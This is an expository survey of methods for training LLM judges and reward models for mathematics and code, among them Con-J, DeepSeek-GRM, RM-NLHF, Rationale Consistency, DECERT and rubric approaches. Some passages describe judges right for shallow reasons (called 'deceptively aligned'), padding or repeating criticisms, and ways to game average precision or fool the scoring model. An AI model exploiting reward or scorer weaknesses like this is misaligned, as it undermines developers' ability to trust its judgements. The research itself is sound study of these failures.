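A judge can learn to write reasons from data that contains only labels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, trained a judge called Con-J on judgements it had written itself. The starting model, with 7 billion parameters, judged each pair of answers eight times. A program sorted the judgements by whether the verdict matched the label and combined correct ones with incorrect ones. For the divisibility pair, one combination might be "47 is right, because the other answer counts six numbers twice" and "53 is right, because the steps are clear". DPO then made the correct judgement more likely and the incorrect one less likely.

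On some pairs, all eight judgements choose the same answer, so there is nothing to contrast. The developers then ask the model for two more judgements, each to match a hint about which answer is better. One hint is correct and the other is wrong.

Training raised the judge's accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on school mathematics and from 61.7% to 70.1% on code. The best scalar models trained on the same labels reached 84.8% and 69.6%, so the judge matched them and also gave readable reasons. On creative writing, the judge had a clear lead, 72.4% to 69.4%.

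When the model imitated its own correct judgements without contrasting them with incorrect ones, it reached only 64.2% on mathematics and 63.5% on code, barely better than with no training. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because correct judgements of different pairs can share almost all their words, as in "answer 1 has logical errors" and "answer 2 has logical errors". A model that imitates both may learn the phrase without learning when it applies. A judge that imitates reference explanations might have the same problem, although explanations from a person or a stronger model would contain more for it to learn.

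Writing rationales also made the judge less sensitive to biased labels. Ye and colleagues made the preferred answer more verbose in every training pair. On test pairs where the shorter answer was better, the judge trained to write rationales was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a version trained without them.

DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also writes its own criteria (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). It states some principles for the question, criticises each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Its reward is 1 if the answer labelled better gets the highest score, and −1 if it doesn't or if it ties for highest.

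Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on sampled judgements that agreed with the labels. For pairs the judge rarely got right, they could add the label to the prompt, but the resulting critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. This is direct evidence that explanations written to fit a label can be flawed. Liu and colleagues therefore favoured reinforcement learning, where the judge has to reach the verdict without seeing the label.

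A judge of this kind can also improve its verdicts by judging a pair several times and adding up the scores. If three judgements score the answer 47 at 8, 6 and 9, and the answer 53 at 7, 7 and 5, the totals are 23 and 19. The totals correctly rank 47 first, although the second judgement scored 53 higher. A small additional model can discard judgements that look unreliable.

This did not make DeepSeek-GRM especially good at recognising correct answers. PPE Correctness is a benchmark of answers that are clearly right or wrong, in mathematics and code among other fields. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a score of 60.4 for DeepSeek-GRM on this benchmark, or 63.2 with the additional model. A scalar model of similar size that Liu and colleagues trained as a baseline scored 66.7. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM was well ahead, with 88.5 against the baseline's 81.7.

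Chen and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which has to solve a mathematics or coding problem before comparing the answers, scored 91.8% on the mathematics pairs of RM-Bench and 74.1% on the code pairs. The previous best results were 73% and 63%. Solving first probably helps more in mathematics because the judge can compare final answers, whereas a correct program can look quite different from the judge's own.

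That version of RM-R1 never imitated explanations of preferences. It started from a reasoning model and learned to judge from verdict rewards alone. Other versions started from ordinary chat models. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out these models' full reasoning ability, so they first had them imitate a stronger model's explanations. Critics of verdict-only training can point out that even the version that skipped this step depended on written reasoning, since its starting model had learned from about 800,000 examples. Supporters can reply that these examples did not have to be about preference pairs, because a judge that can count multiples of 15 can find the error in the answer 53 even if it has never been taught why one answer beats another.

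*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's own reasoning with several kinds of outside help. The judges were small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first, and they saw each RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results on the benchmark's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code.

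| Help given to the judge | Accuracy (%) | Computation relative to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 77.06 | 1.00 |
| Seven example pairs with verdicts | 79.15 | 8.74 |
| A rubric | 78.52 | 1.26 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.65 | 1.55 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.08 | 2.45 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points, more than twice as much as any other aid. It also made the verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. When the two answers swapped places, the model changed its verdict on about 24% of reasoning pairs with the plain prompt, but on fewer than 4% with reasoning. On safety questions, however, the rubric helped more, raising accuracy to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to 87.7%. Whether a refusal is proper depends on a policy, which a model can't work out from the question as it can work out a sum.

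Judges that find their own reasons did better in the comparison, but it left out the most relevant alternative, which is examples with explanations. The seven examples came with only verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether explained examples would have done better.

A reward based only on the verdict can also reinforce an unsound rationale when the verdict is correct. Defenders of this kind of reward can answer that an unsound reason that works on one pair will fail on others. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that Con-J's rationales on mathematics became more accurate during training, although only the labels guided it.

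### Labels from tests, answer keys and proof checkers

In mathematics and code, a program can often decide whether an answer is right. Developers can use its decisions to label pairs, or to reward the policy directly without a reward model. If a problem asks how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, an answer key marks 47 as correct and 53 as wrong. A test suite runs a list function on chosen inputs. A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A policy could submit a Lean proof that the count is exactly 47, but Lean would reject any proof that it is 53.

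These checks aren't affected by headings, confident wording or labeler bias, and an explanation would add nothing to the reward. But if every program in a GRPO group fails the tests, the policy learns nothing from the group, and an almost correct program gets the same reward as a hopeless one.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, tested whether checks that take less computation could replace running the code. Their five rewards depended on whether the output had the right format, was valid code, passed static checking (an analysis of the program without running it) or passed tests, and on how closely it resembled a reference solution. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are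 diffusion models, which refine the whole program in several passes.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on two benchmarks, HumanEval and the more difficult LiveCodeBench.

| Model | HumanEval, before training | Test reward | Static checking | LiveCodeBench, before training | Test reward | Static checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 30.0 |
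| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 68.3 | 73.8 | 17.4 | 19.9 | 18.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests. It also saves time, because running the programs roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. Most of the differences are small, though. HumanEval has 164 problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder's gain from the test reward amounts to five of them.

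Training on a narrower reward can make a model worse at coding when the check is easy to satisfy. Rewarding DiffuCoder for valid syntax alone lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. Rewarding it for resembling the reference solution raised its HumanEval score slightly but nearly halved its LiveCodeBench score, from 13.4% to 7.1%.

### What a check leaves unjudged

Even a test suite checks only the cases it contains. If its inputs are n = 1, 2 and 3, the faulty list function passes, and the policy gets full reward for code that fails at n = 0. *Themis* describes further limits. Tests need code that runs on its own, whereas most real programs depend on other software. Developers who lack tests often have a language model write them. Methods for doing this tend to accept a test because the model's own solutions agree with it, so the test and the solutions can share a mistake.

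Tests also don't measure how well the code is written. Suppose a policy writes two correct versions of the list function, one named `f` with no comments and the other with a descriptive name and a documentation string. Both pass every test and get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the version that a colleague could maintain. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success leaves out efficiency, readability and maintainability.

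Correctness labels don't make up for the omission. When *Themis* trained its 8-billion-parameter model on correctness pairs alone, the model scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability, compared with 86.1% when trained on all the data. The 8-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler, the reward model whose labels come from tests, has a similar but smaller gap on the same benchmark, scoring 87.4% on correctness and 73.5% on readability.

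In mathematics, an answer key accepts a solution whose errors cancel. For example, the number of integers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or 5 is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, but a solution that computes 32 + 21 − 6 also gets 47. An answer key can't check an informal proof, written in ordinary language, because the conclusion is known in advance and only the argument can be wrong. Somebody could translate the proof into a language that a formal checker can read, but the translation may change the claim. If "divisible by 3 or 5" became "divisible by 3 and 5", the checker would accept a correct proof that the count is 6.

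Defenders of labels can reply that developers should use checks wherever they work and preference pairs for the rest. Liu and colleagues likewise justify training reward models on the grounds that simple rules often can't capture complex preferences. This approach looks practical for readability, because commits supply many labels and a scalar model can learn from them. Informal proofs take more work to label. An expert who marks one proof as better than another has usually found the faulty step first, so leaving out the explanation saves only the time it takes to write that step down.

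## The view that the judge's reasons must be checked

Defenders of labels expect training to correct unsound reasons, because a reason that happens to work on one pair should fail on others. Their critics answer that this won't work because a judge can too easily get a comparison right by luck. They think a developer who wants sound reasons has to check the reasons and reward the sound ones.

### Two outcomes are easy to guess

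RM-NLHF, a method from Wang and colleagues, rewards a judge when its critique overlaps with a human's. Their main argument for it is that a judge comparing two answers can pick the right one half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of correct reasoning. In mathematics, a correct final answer is good evidence when there are many possible answers. If a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, a random guess between 0 and 100 will hit the correct answer, 47, about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that developers who train models on mathematics already avoid questions with few possible answers. Some drop multiple-choice questions and others turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, but a pairwise comparison always has two options and can't be changed in this way.

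When only the verdict is rewarded, a lucky verdict reinforces whatever reasons came with it. Random reasons do little lasting damage, because their rewards and penalties cancel out over many pairs. But a shallow reason that is right slightly more often than not is reinforced overall. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs, a judge that always chooses it because "it is more detailed" gets more reward than one that guesses, without checking either answer.

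To see how often this happens, Wang and colleagues compared two tasks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, models very rarely reached a correct answer through a faulty solution. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, the dataset with written human justifications, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which was trained with rewards for its verdicts.

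A critique counted as "flawed" if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it had too little in common with the annotator's. Such a critique may be false, or true but irrelevant. In one example, the judge and the annotator preferred the same answer about the French Revolution for different reasons. The judge liked its structure and called both answers factually correct, while the annotator had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. HelpSteer3 annotators often cited presentation themselves, so some of the mismatches are probably differences of taste. The figures cover conversation and science as well as code, so the rate for mathematics and code alone could be higher or lower.

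### Scoring a critique against a human's

A developer who wants to reward good critiques needs an automatic way to recognise them. Wang and colleagues took 49 critiques written by judges, marked each by hand as correct or incorrect, and tested three ways of predicting the marks. In the first, a language model assessed the judge's critique without seeing a human's critique. In the second, the model compared all the points in the judge's critique with those in the human's. In the third, it compared only the main arguments, those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. The table shows the percentage of critiques on which each method agreed with the marks.

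| Scoring model | No human critique | All points | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

The human critique helped every model, especially the weakest. Comparing two texts is easier than finding the error in an answer. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with main arguments because Gemini cost more than seven times as much. That combination was right on 42 of the 49 critiques, but with so small a sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

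The comparison produces an F1 score, a standard measure of overlap:

F1 = 2 · (matching arguments) / (judge's arguments + human's arguments)

RM-NLHF adds its bonus to the reward for a correct verdict if F1 is above 0.5. The developer sets the bonus between 0 and 1. One of the judge's arguments matches one of the human's only if both make the same point about the same answer. If the human identified a fatal error, it counts as the human's only argument, and the judge has to find that error.

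The formula discourages padding. In the divisibility pair, the double counting would be the only human argument. A rationale that cites it alone has an F1 of 1. Adding a second argument lowers the score to 0.67, and adding a third lowers it to exactly 0.5, so the judge loses the bonus even though it found the error. Wang and colleagues had first tried rewarding recall, the share of the human's arguments that the judge found, but the judge then produced far too many criticisms and its benchmark scores fell. Later in training, judges also learned to repeat the same criticism, so the scoring prompt now gives 0 to any critique that does this.

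Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so little is lost by withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts. When they gave the bonus to wrong verdicts too, accuracy fell.

### Extending the score to pairs without explanations

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs for RM-NLHF had human critiques. The rest, including nearly 36,000 pairs in mathematics and code, had none. Adding the bonus only for pairs with a human critique gave worse results than using no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the conflict between two kinds of reward.

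They therefore trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM reads the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique, and outputs a number. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the developers can calculate the true reward. On other pairs, a correct verdict earns

1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

With a bonus of 0.5, a critique that MetaRM rates at 1.3 earns 1.3, and one that it rates at 0.8 still earns 1. The judge's style changes during training, and a fixed MetaRM gradually loses accuracy, so the developers update it at every step. (*EnGRICH* meets the same shortage of critiques with a helper model that writes key points for new pairs.)

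RM-NLHF beat an otherwise identical judge without the bonus on all seven benchmarks in the comparison. The paper reports an average of 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, against 61.6 without the bonus, so the gain is about two points rather than three. Each judge also picked the best of eight answers written by another model. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the programs RM-NLHF picked were correct 86.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the judge without the bonus. The model that wrote the programs averaged 77.1% without any selection, so using the judge without the bonus slightly lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, the two judges were much closer, at 67.6% and 66.0%.

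### Matching single points

RM-NLHF gives the same bonus to a critique that barely passes and to one that covers everything. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a finer measure, Rationale Consistency. GPT-5 splits each human justification from HelpSteer3 into separate points, merges duplicates and drops vague remarks. It would probably reduce the explanation of the divisibility pair to one point, that the second answer doesn't subtract the six numbers divisible by both 3 and 5.

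The judge lists its reasons from most to least important before it gives a verdict. Another model then matches these reasons to the human's points and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason such as "The second answer contains a logical error" scores 0 because it doesn't locate the error. Each reason can match only one point, so one broad remark can't count for several. Rationale Consistency is the total score of the matches divided by the number of human points, averaged over all pairs of answers.

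Nineteen models took the test, with five reasons allowed per pair. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models chose the answer that the annotators preferred. o3 counted characters and found that at least two advertisements in the other answer were too long. o3-mini praised the better answer for a heading that described its advertisements as shorter than 100 characters, but didn't check their length.

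Even the best models scored only about 0.4, so they missed more than half of what the annotators had written down. Wang and colleagues call judges that are right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide other goals, and nothing in these results suggests that the judges intend to do that.

### Training on the points

To train a judge, Wang and colleagues turn the matches into a reward with average precision, a measure from search engines:

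AP = (sum of P@k over each position k that holds a match) / (number of human points)

Here P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. If the annotator made two points and the judge's first and third reasons match them, P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the matches were in second and third place, AP would be 0.58. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts the important reasons first.

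The final reward is AP multiplied by 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one. When the developers rewarded AP alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Adding the two rewards left such contradictions in 16.5% of judgements, compared with 0.9% when the rewards were multiplied.

The table compares verdict-only training with the combined reward for two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters.

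| Accuracy (%) | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, combined | 30B, verdict-only | 30B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 92.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| RM-Bench, code | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.6 | 91.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench, code | 85.7 | 90.5 | 76.2 | 95.2 |

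Accuracy on code rose in all four comparisons, which Wang and colleagues link to the code in HelpSteer3. In mathematics, only the smaller model improved. JudgeBench has few pairs in these fields, so the larger model's rise from 76.2% to 95.2% on code amounts to eight more pairs judged correctly.

During training, the judge learned to choose the labelled answer equally well with either reward, but the two rewards had opposite effects on its reasons. Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with the verdict-only reward and rose to 0.37 with the combined one. The share of reasons that cited concrete evidence, 93.6% before training, fell to 45.4% with the verdict-only reward and rose to 98.7% with the combined one. In the preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws, and found that reasons praising one answer without comparing it to the other grew from 18%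 to 62% under verdict-only training.

Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the combined reward favors agreement with HelpSteer3 annotators and the test measures that same agreement. On creative writing, which other people had annotated, Rationale Consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The decline under verdict-only training is more informative because it also appeared on creative writing, where Rationale Consistency fell to 0.17.

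This decline conflicts with the evidence from Con-J, whose rationales on mathematics became more accurate even though it learned only from labels. The data may explain the difference. In mathematics the label nearly always depends on correctness, so shallow reasons often lead to the wrong verdict. Many HelpSteer3 annotators cared about clarity and detail, so a judge can do well there by citing those qualities. The training method may also matter, since Con-J learned by contrasting right and wrong judgements with DPO.

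### Three rewards for the same judgements

The divisibility pair shows how the rewards differ. Suppose that the judge writes three judgements:

- The first chooses 47 because a single line is easier to read than a page of headings.
- The second chooses 47 because the other answer counts the multiples of 15 twice.
- The third chooses 53 because its steps are numbered.

The table gives each judgement's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. It assumes that the bonus for RM-NLHF is 0.5 and that the only point in the reference explanation is the double counting.

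| Judgement | Verdict-only | RM-NLHF | Rationale Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, for its layout | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.27) | 0 (−0.71) |
| 47, for the double counting | 1 (+0.71) | 1.5 (+1.07) | 1 (+1.41) |
| 53, for its numbered steps | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.71) |

Only Rationale Consistency discourages the judge from choosing an answer for its layout. Under this reward, a judge that chooses the right answer for that reason scores no better than one that chooses the wrong answer.

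RM-NLHF and Rationale Consistency also differ when a judgement mentions the layout before the double counting. The judgement's F1 is 0.67, so RM-NLHF still gives the full reward of 1.5. Its average precision is only 0.5, so Rationale Consistency gives half.

With the stricter reward, the judge learns nothing from the pair if no judgement in the group mentions the double counting, because Rationale Consistency gives them all 0. The other two rewards would still train it to prefer 47. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in practice, because verdict accuracy rose as quickly with the combined reward as without it.

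### When several reasons are valid

A judge can be right for a reason that the annotator didn't write down. It might count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, find 53 of them, and conclude that the correct answer is 100 − 53 = 47. This proves the verdict without mentioning double counting, so a strict comparison with the reference explanation would give it little credit. Similarly, a program may have two bugs when the annotator noticed only one. Some of the gap between 0.4 and a perfect score must come from cases like these.

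Wang and colleagues defend Rationale Consistency by pointing out that it ranks models in much the same order on HelpSteer3 and on the creative-writing pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the measure can separate strong judges from weak ones. But training rewards particular reasons, and the correlation doesn't show that a reason is wrong if the annotator left it out. The same objection applies to *R-Align*.

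Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid the problem by not using reference explanations. Their method, DECERT, scores a rationale on whether it is valid and supports its verdict. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B converts the speed of light to metres per hour by dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and gives about five minutes. Two judgements choose A. The rationale in the first identifies the conversion error, while the rationale in the second describes five minutes as factually correct and favours A mostly for its presentation. DECERT gives the first rationale 0.98 and the second 0.49.

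Each score combines three others, all between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims in the rationale are true and follow from one another. A conclusion that rests on a false claim gets that claim's low score.
- **Coverage** measures how much of what matters the rationale addresses. A language model that hasn't seen the rationale lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison, and weights them by importance.
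- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the scores for soundness, coverage and decision support, so a rationale that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. In the example, both rationales had full marks for decision support, but the second scored lower on soundness (0.23 against 0.94) and coverage (0.5 against 1).

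Decision support starts from fixed weights. For code and science, these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Each criterion counts as +1 if the chosen answer wins on it, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. A criterion that the rationale doesn't settle counts as −1, the worst case. The score is then

decision support = (1 + weighted total) / 2

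Suppose a rationale establishes only that 47 is correct and 53 is not. The total is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the score is 0.40. If the rationale adds that the answers tie on everything else, the score rises to 0.70. If it instead says that the tidy answer is clearer and that the other two criteria are ties, the score is about 0.63. Under DECERT, a rationale therefore scores higher if it covers the other criteria as well as the decisive error, though honestly conceding one of them earns slightly less than calling it a tie.

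Sun and colleagues collected eight training judgements for each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts were right and others wrong, they paired the judgement that had the highest total score with the one that had the lowest, and used DPO to make the first more likely. Judgements with correct verdicts always ranked above those with wrong ones. If all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst, as long as the scores differed by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 judgement pairs came from these all-correct groups, where a reward based only on the verdict gives no training signal.

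Compared with judges trained on the same data using verdicts alone, DECERT raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 63.3% to 67.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the gains in mathematics and code were small. The largest on RM-Bench was Qwen's rise in code, from 60.7% to 64.6%. On JudgeBench, neither model improved in mathematics.

The effect on rationales was clearer. Their agreement with points made by humans, measured by average precision, rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although the judge never saw human explanations in training. When Sun and colleagues edited answers to change an important issue, the Llama judge's assessment changed with it 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. They caution that these results do not prove that the written reasons produced the verdict.

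DECERT still relies on a kind of reference, its list of issues. GPT-4o mini wrote the lists. In a test on 500 examples with human annotations, it found only 29% of the issues that people had recorded, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. GPT-4o found 30% of the recorded issues. Some of the unmatched issues may be valid, as a judge's unmatched reasons may be. But a rationale can also lose coverage for omitting an unimportant issue, or keep full coverage despite missing the important error.

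### When a language model does the checking

All three methods use a language model to score the rationales, and that model may be biased. Wang and colleagues reply that the matching in Rationale Consistency is a fairly simple task. They scored several judges twice, once with a relatively weak Qwen model and once with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the two sets of scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983). But these scores are averages over many pairs, so errors on single pairs could cancel out, whereas in training each error changes the reward for a particular judgement. In their preprint, they also argue that matching single points is more reliable than RM-NLHF's comparison of whole critiques, but they don't test the two side by side.

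Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RM-NLHF's scores are imperfect. GPT-5 mini misjudged seven of the 49 critiques, and they say such errors can make training unstable. Their main safeguard is to withhold the bonus from wrong verdicts, which limits what a judge can gain by fooling the scorer.

Average precision can also be exploited, because extra reasons at the end of a list never lower it. A judge could add guesses, and any that matched would raise its score. The gain would be small, since a single match in tenth place earns at most 0.1, but the developers set no limit on the number of reasons during training.

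Sun and colleagues tested their scores by damaging 2,000 judgements on purpose. The overall score fell noticeably in 89.5% of cases when they replaced the evidence with invented details, and in 92.0% when they reversed the verdict. It fell in only 67.4% when they removed reasons that supported the verdict. It also fell in 16.5% of cases when they added a true advantage of the losing answer, which should not have lowered the score.

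The choice between the methods depends partly on the checking model's ability. If it has a reference explanation, it only has to recognise that two sentences describe the same error; otherwise it has to work out that 15 has six multiples up to 100, or that `xs[-0:]` returns the whole list. In the test with 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance without the human's critique. DECERT divides the task into smaller checks, which should make it easier, but a checking model that can't find the bug in a program still can't tell whether the judge has found it.

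## The view that pairs should be turned into written criteria

A reference explanation applies to only one pair. The remark that `xs[-n:]` fails at n = 0 helps a developer grade judgements of the two list functions, but not of a third program with a different bug. Supporters of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging answers, want to record the lesson in a form that others can reuse. For the list function, one criterion might be "returns exactly n items for every allowed n", and a judge can check any program against it.

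It is hard to choose how general a criterion should be. "Contains no errors" applies to every program but doesn't help anyone find a bug. "Does not use `xs[-n:]`" catches this bug but also rejects a correct program that handles n = 0 separately and uses `xs[-n:]` otherwise.

### OpenRubrics: criteria from the prompt alone

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, gave a language model a prompt with a better and a worse answer, labelled as such, and had it write two sorts of criteria. Hard rules restate explicit requirements of the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles generalise from what made the better answer better. The instructions forbid any criterion that mentions a particular fact, name or topic, so a criterion could not mention the six multiples of 15 and would have to say something like "avoids counting the same item twice". The same model then judges the pair using the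 rubric, and the developers keep the rubric if the verdict matches the label.

The answers are needed only to make the training data. One 8-billion-parameter model learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and a second learns to judge answers with it. Developers can therefore store one rubric and use it for every answer to a prompt. Even without stored rubrics, the two models took 131 seconds to judge 100 samples, compared with 171 and 260 seconds for two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1.

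The judge averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks that mostly cover conversation and following instructions, while an untrained model of the same size that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 57.7. The evidence for mathematics and code is indirect. Liu and colleagues used the judge's preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and its score on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, rose from 47.1 to 51.5 in mathematics and from 45.0 to 52.9 in coding.

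A model that writes criteria before seeing any answers has to foresee the mistakes. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 1,147 pairs, nearly half of them in coding, science and mathematics, and favours pairs whose worse answer looks better. Experts wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy, and the reported gap between model-written and human rubrics was 27 points. Criteria written without seeing the answers can evidently work well, but the models tested often missed important criteria.

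### Adding criteria while the policy trains

A developer can also wait for the mistakes to appear. In the method of Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, each training prompt starts with a rubric written by people, in which every criterion has a weight. At each step, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. A grader then scores each answer:

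score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Suppose the rubric for the list function gives 6 points for returning the last n items and 2 for documentation, and the grader only considers ordinary values of n. The documented function scores 8/8 and the undocumented one 6/8. If a comparison leads to a new 4-point criterion, "handles n = 0", the documented function falls to 8/12 (0.67) and the undocumented one rises to 10/12 (0.83).

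Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in the policy's gradient. If the ideal reward is a weighted sum of true criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error is at most the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a true criterion lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true and correctly weighted, so it doesn't limit the error from adding a false or wrongly weighted one.

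Some of the added criteria may be bad because these pairs have no preference labels. The comparison shows how two answers differ, but the language model has to determine which differences are improvements. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both versions of the policy make. Gains on questions with definite answers were small. After training on expert questions, accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems was 80.5% with the new criteria and 79.9% with the human rubrics alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 38.1% and 36.2%. When the language model was given single answers instead of pairs, the added criteria lowered accuracy to 78.3% on GSM8K and 33.6% on GPQA, which suggests that the contrast is useful.

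### CDRRM: criteria from a pair's differences

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the rubric writer see both answers at every stage, including when the system is in use. To make training data, a large Qwen3 model profiles each answer separately. It picks relevant qualities to judge, such as factual accuracy or logical consistency, records whether the answer passes on each and how serious any failure is, and quotes the evidence. It then condenses the two profiles into the shortest rubric that separates the answers. As in OpenRubrics, the researchers discard rubrics that lead to the wrong verdict.

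An 8-billion-parameter model learns from about 3,000 examples to write such rubrics directly. A Qwen3 model that was not trained as a judge then applies them. The table compares this judge with two variants of the same size.

| Help given to the judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Rubric from a writer trained without profiles | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| CDRRM rubric | 90.4 | 86.1 |

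A rubric added 11 points on RM-Bench with the profiles but almost nothing without them. The rubric writer needed little data, since 1,000 examples gave nearly the same average as 12,000. Training the judge on a further 3,000 examples left the RM-Bench score roughly unchanged at 85.8%.

However, the judge's prompt switches off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, and none of the three variants is described as using it. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict raised a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on mathematics and code by 19 points. Some of CDRRM's gain may therefore come from the rubric writer doing analysis that the judge could have done itself.

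*CDRRM* doesn't break down its RM-Bench results by subject. On RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, the unchanged 8-billion-parameter judge scored 90.3%, while BR-RM, a reasoning judge of the same size, scored 97.5%.

Two of its examples show what the rubrics look like in these fields. One task is to write a C++ function called `int_to_mini_romank`, and the worse program omits the final k from the name. Without a rubric, the judge treated the k as a typing error and chose the wrong program. The CDRRM rubric required the exact name, and the judge chose correctly. The other task is to find the radius of four equal circles that surround a circle of radius 1. One rule in the rubric requires the solution to reach 1 + √2, and writing that rule takes the same mathematics as judging the pair. If the rubric writer had got the value wrong, the judge would have rejected the correct solution for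 breaking the rule.

### RIGHTDIFF: four stages

Chen and colleagues designed RIGHTDIFF to keep the contrast between two answers while preventing the rubric writer from justifying a favourite. A large Qwen model makes the training examples in four separate steps, without seeing the label. On the list-function pair, the steps might go as follows:

1. The model sees the task and both programs and lists their differences. It marks as material that the documented function returns the whole list at n = 0, while the bare one returns an empty list. It marks the type hints, descriptive name and documentation string as immaterial, because the task doesn't ask for them.
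2. The model sees the task and the list of differences, but not the programs. It writes rules such as "returns exactly n items for every allowed n" and "gives the required result at the smallest and largest n". Each rule must come from a material difference, quote the part of the task that requires it, and include a test. It may not name the correct answer or indicate which program is better.
3. The programs return, and the model compares them on one rule at a time. The bare function wins on both rules.
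4. The model weighs these results and chooses the bare function.

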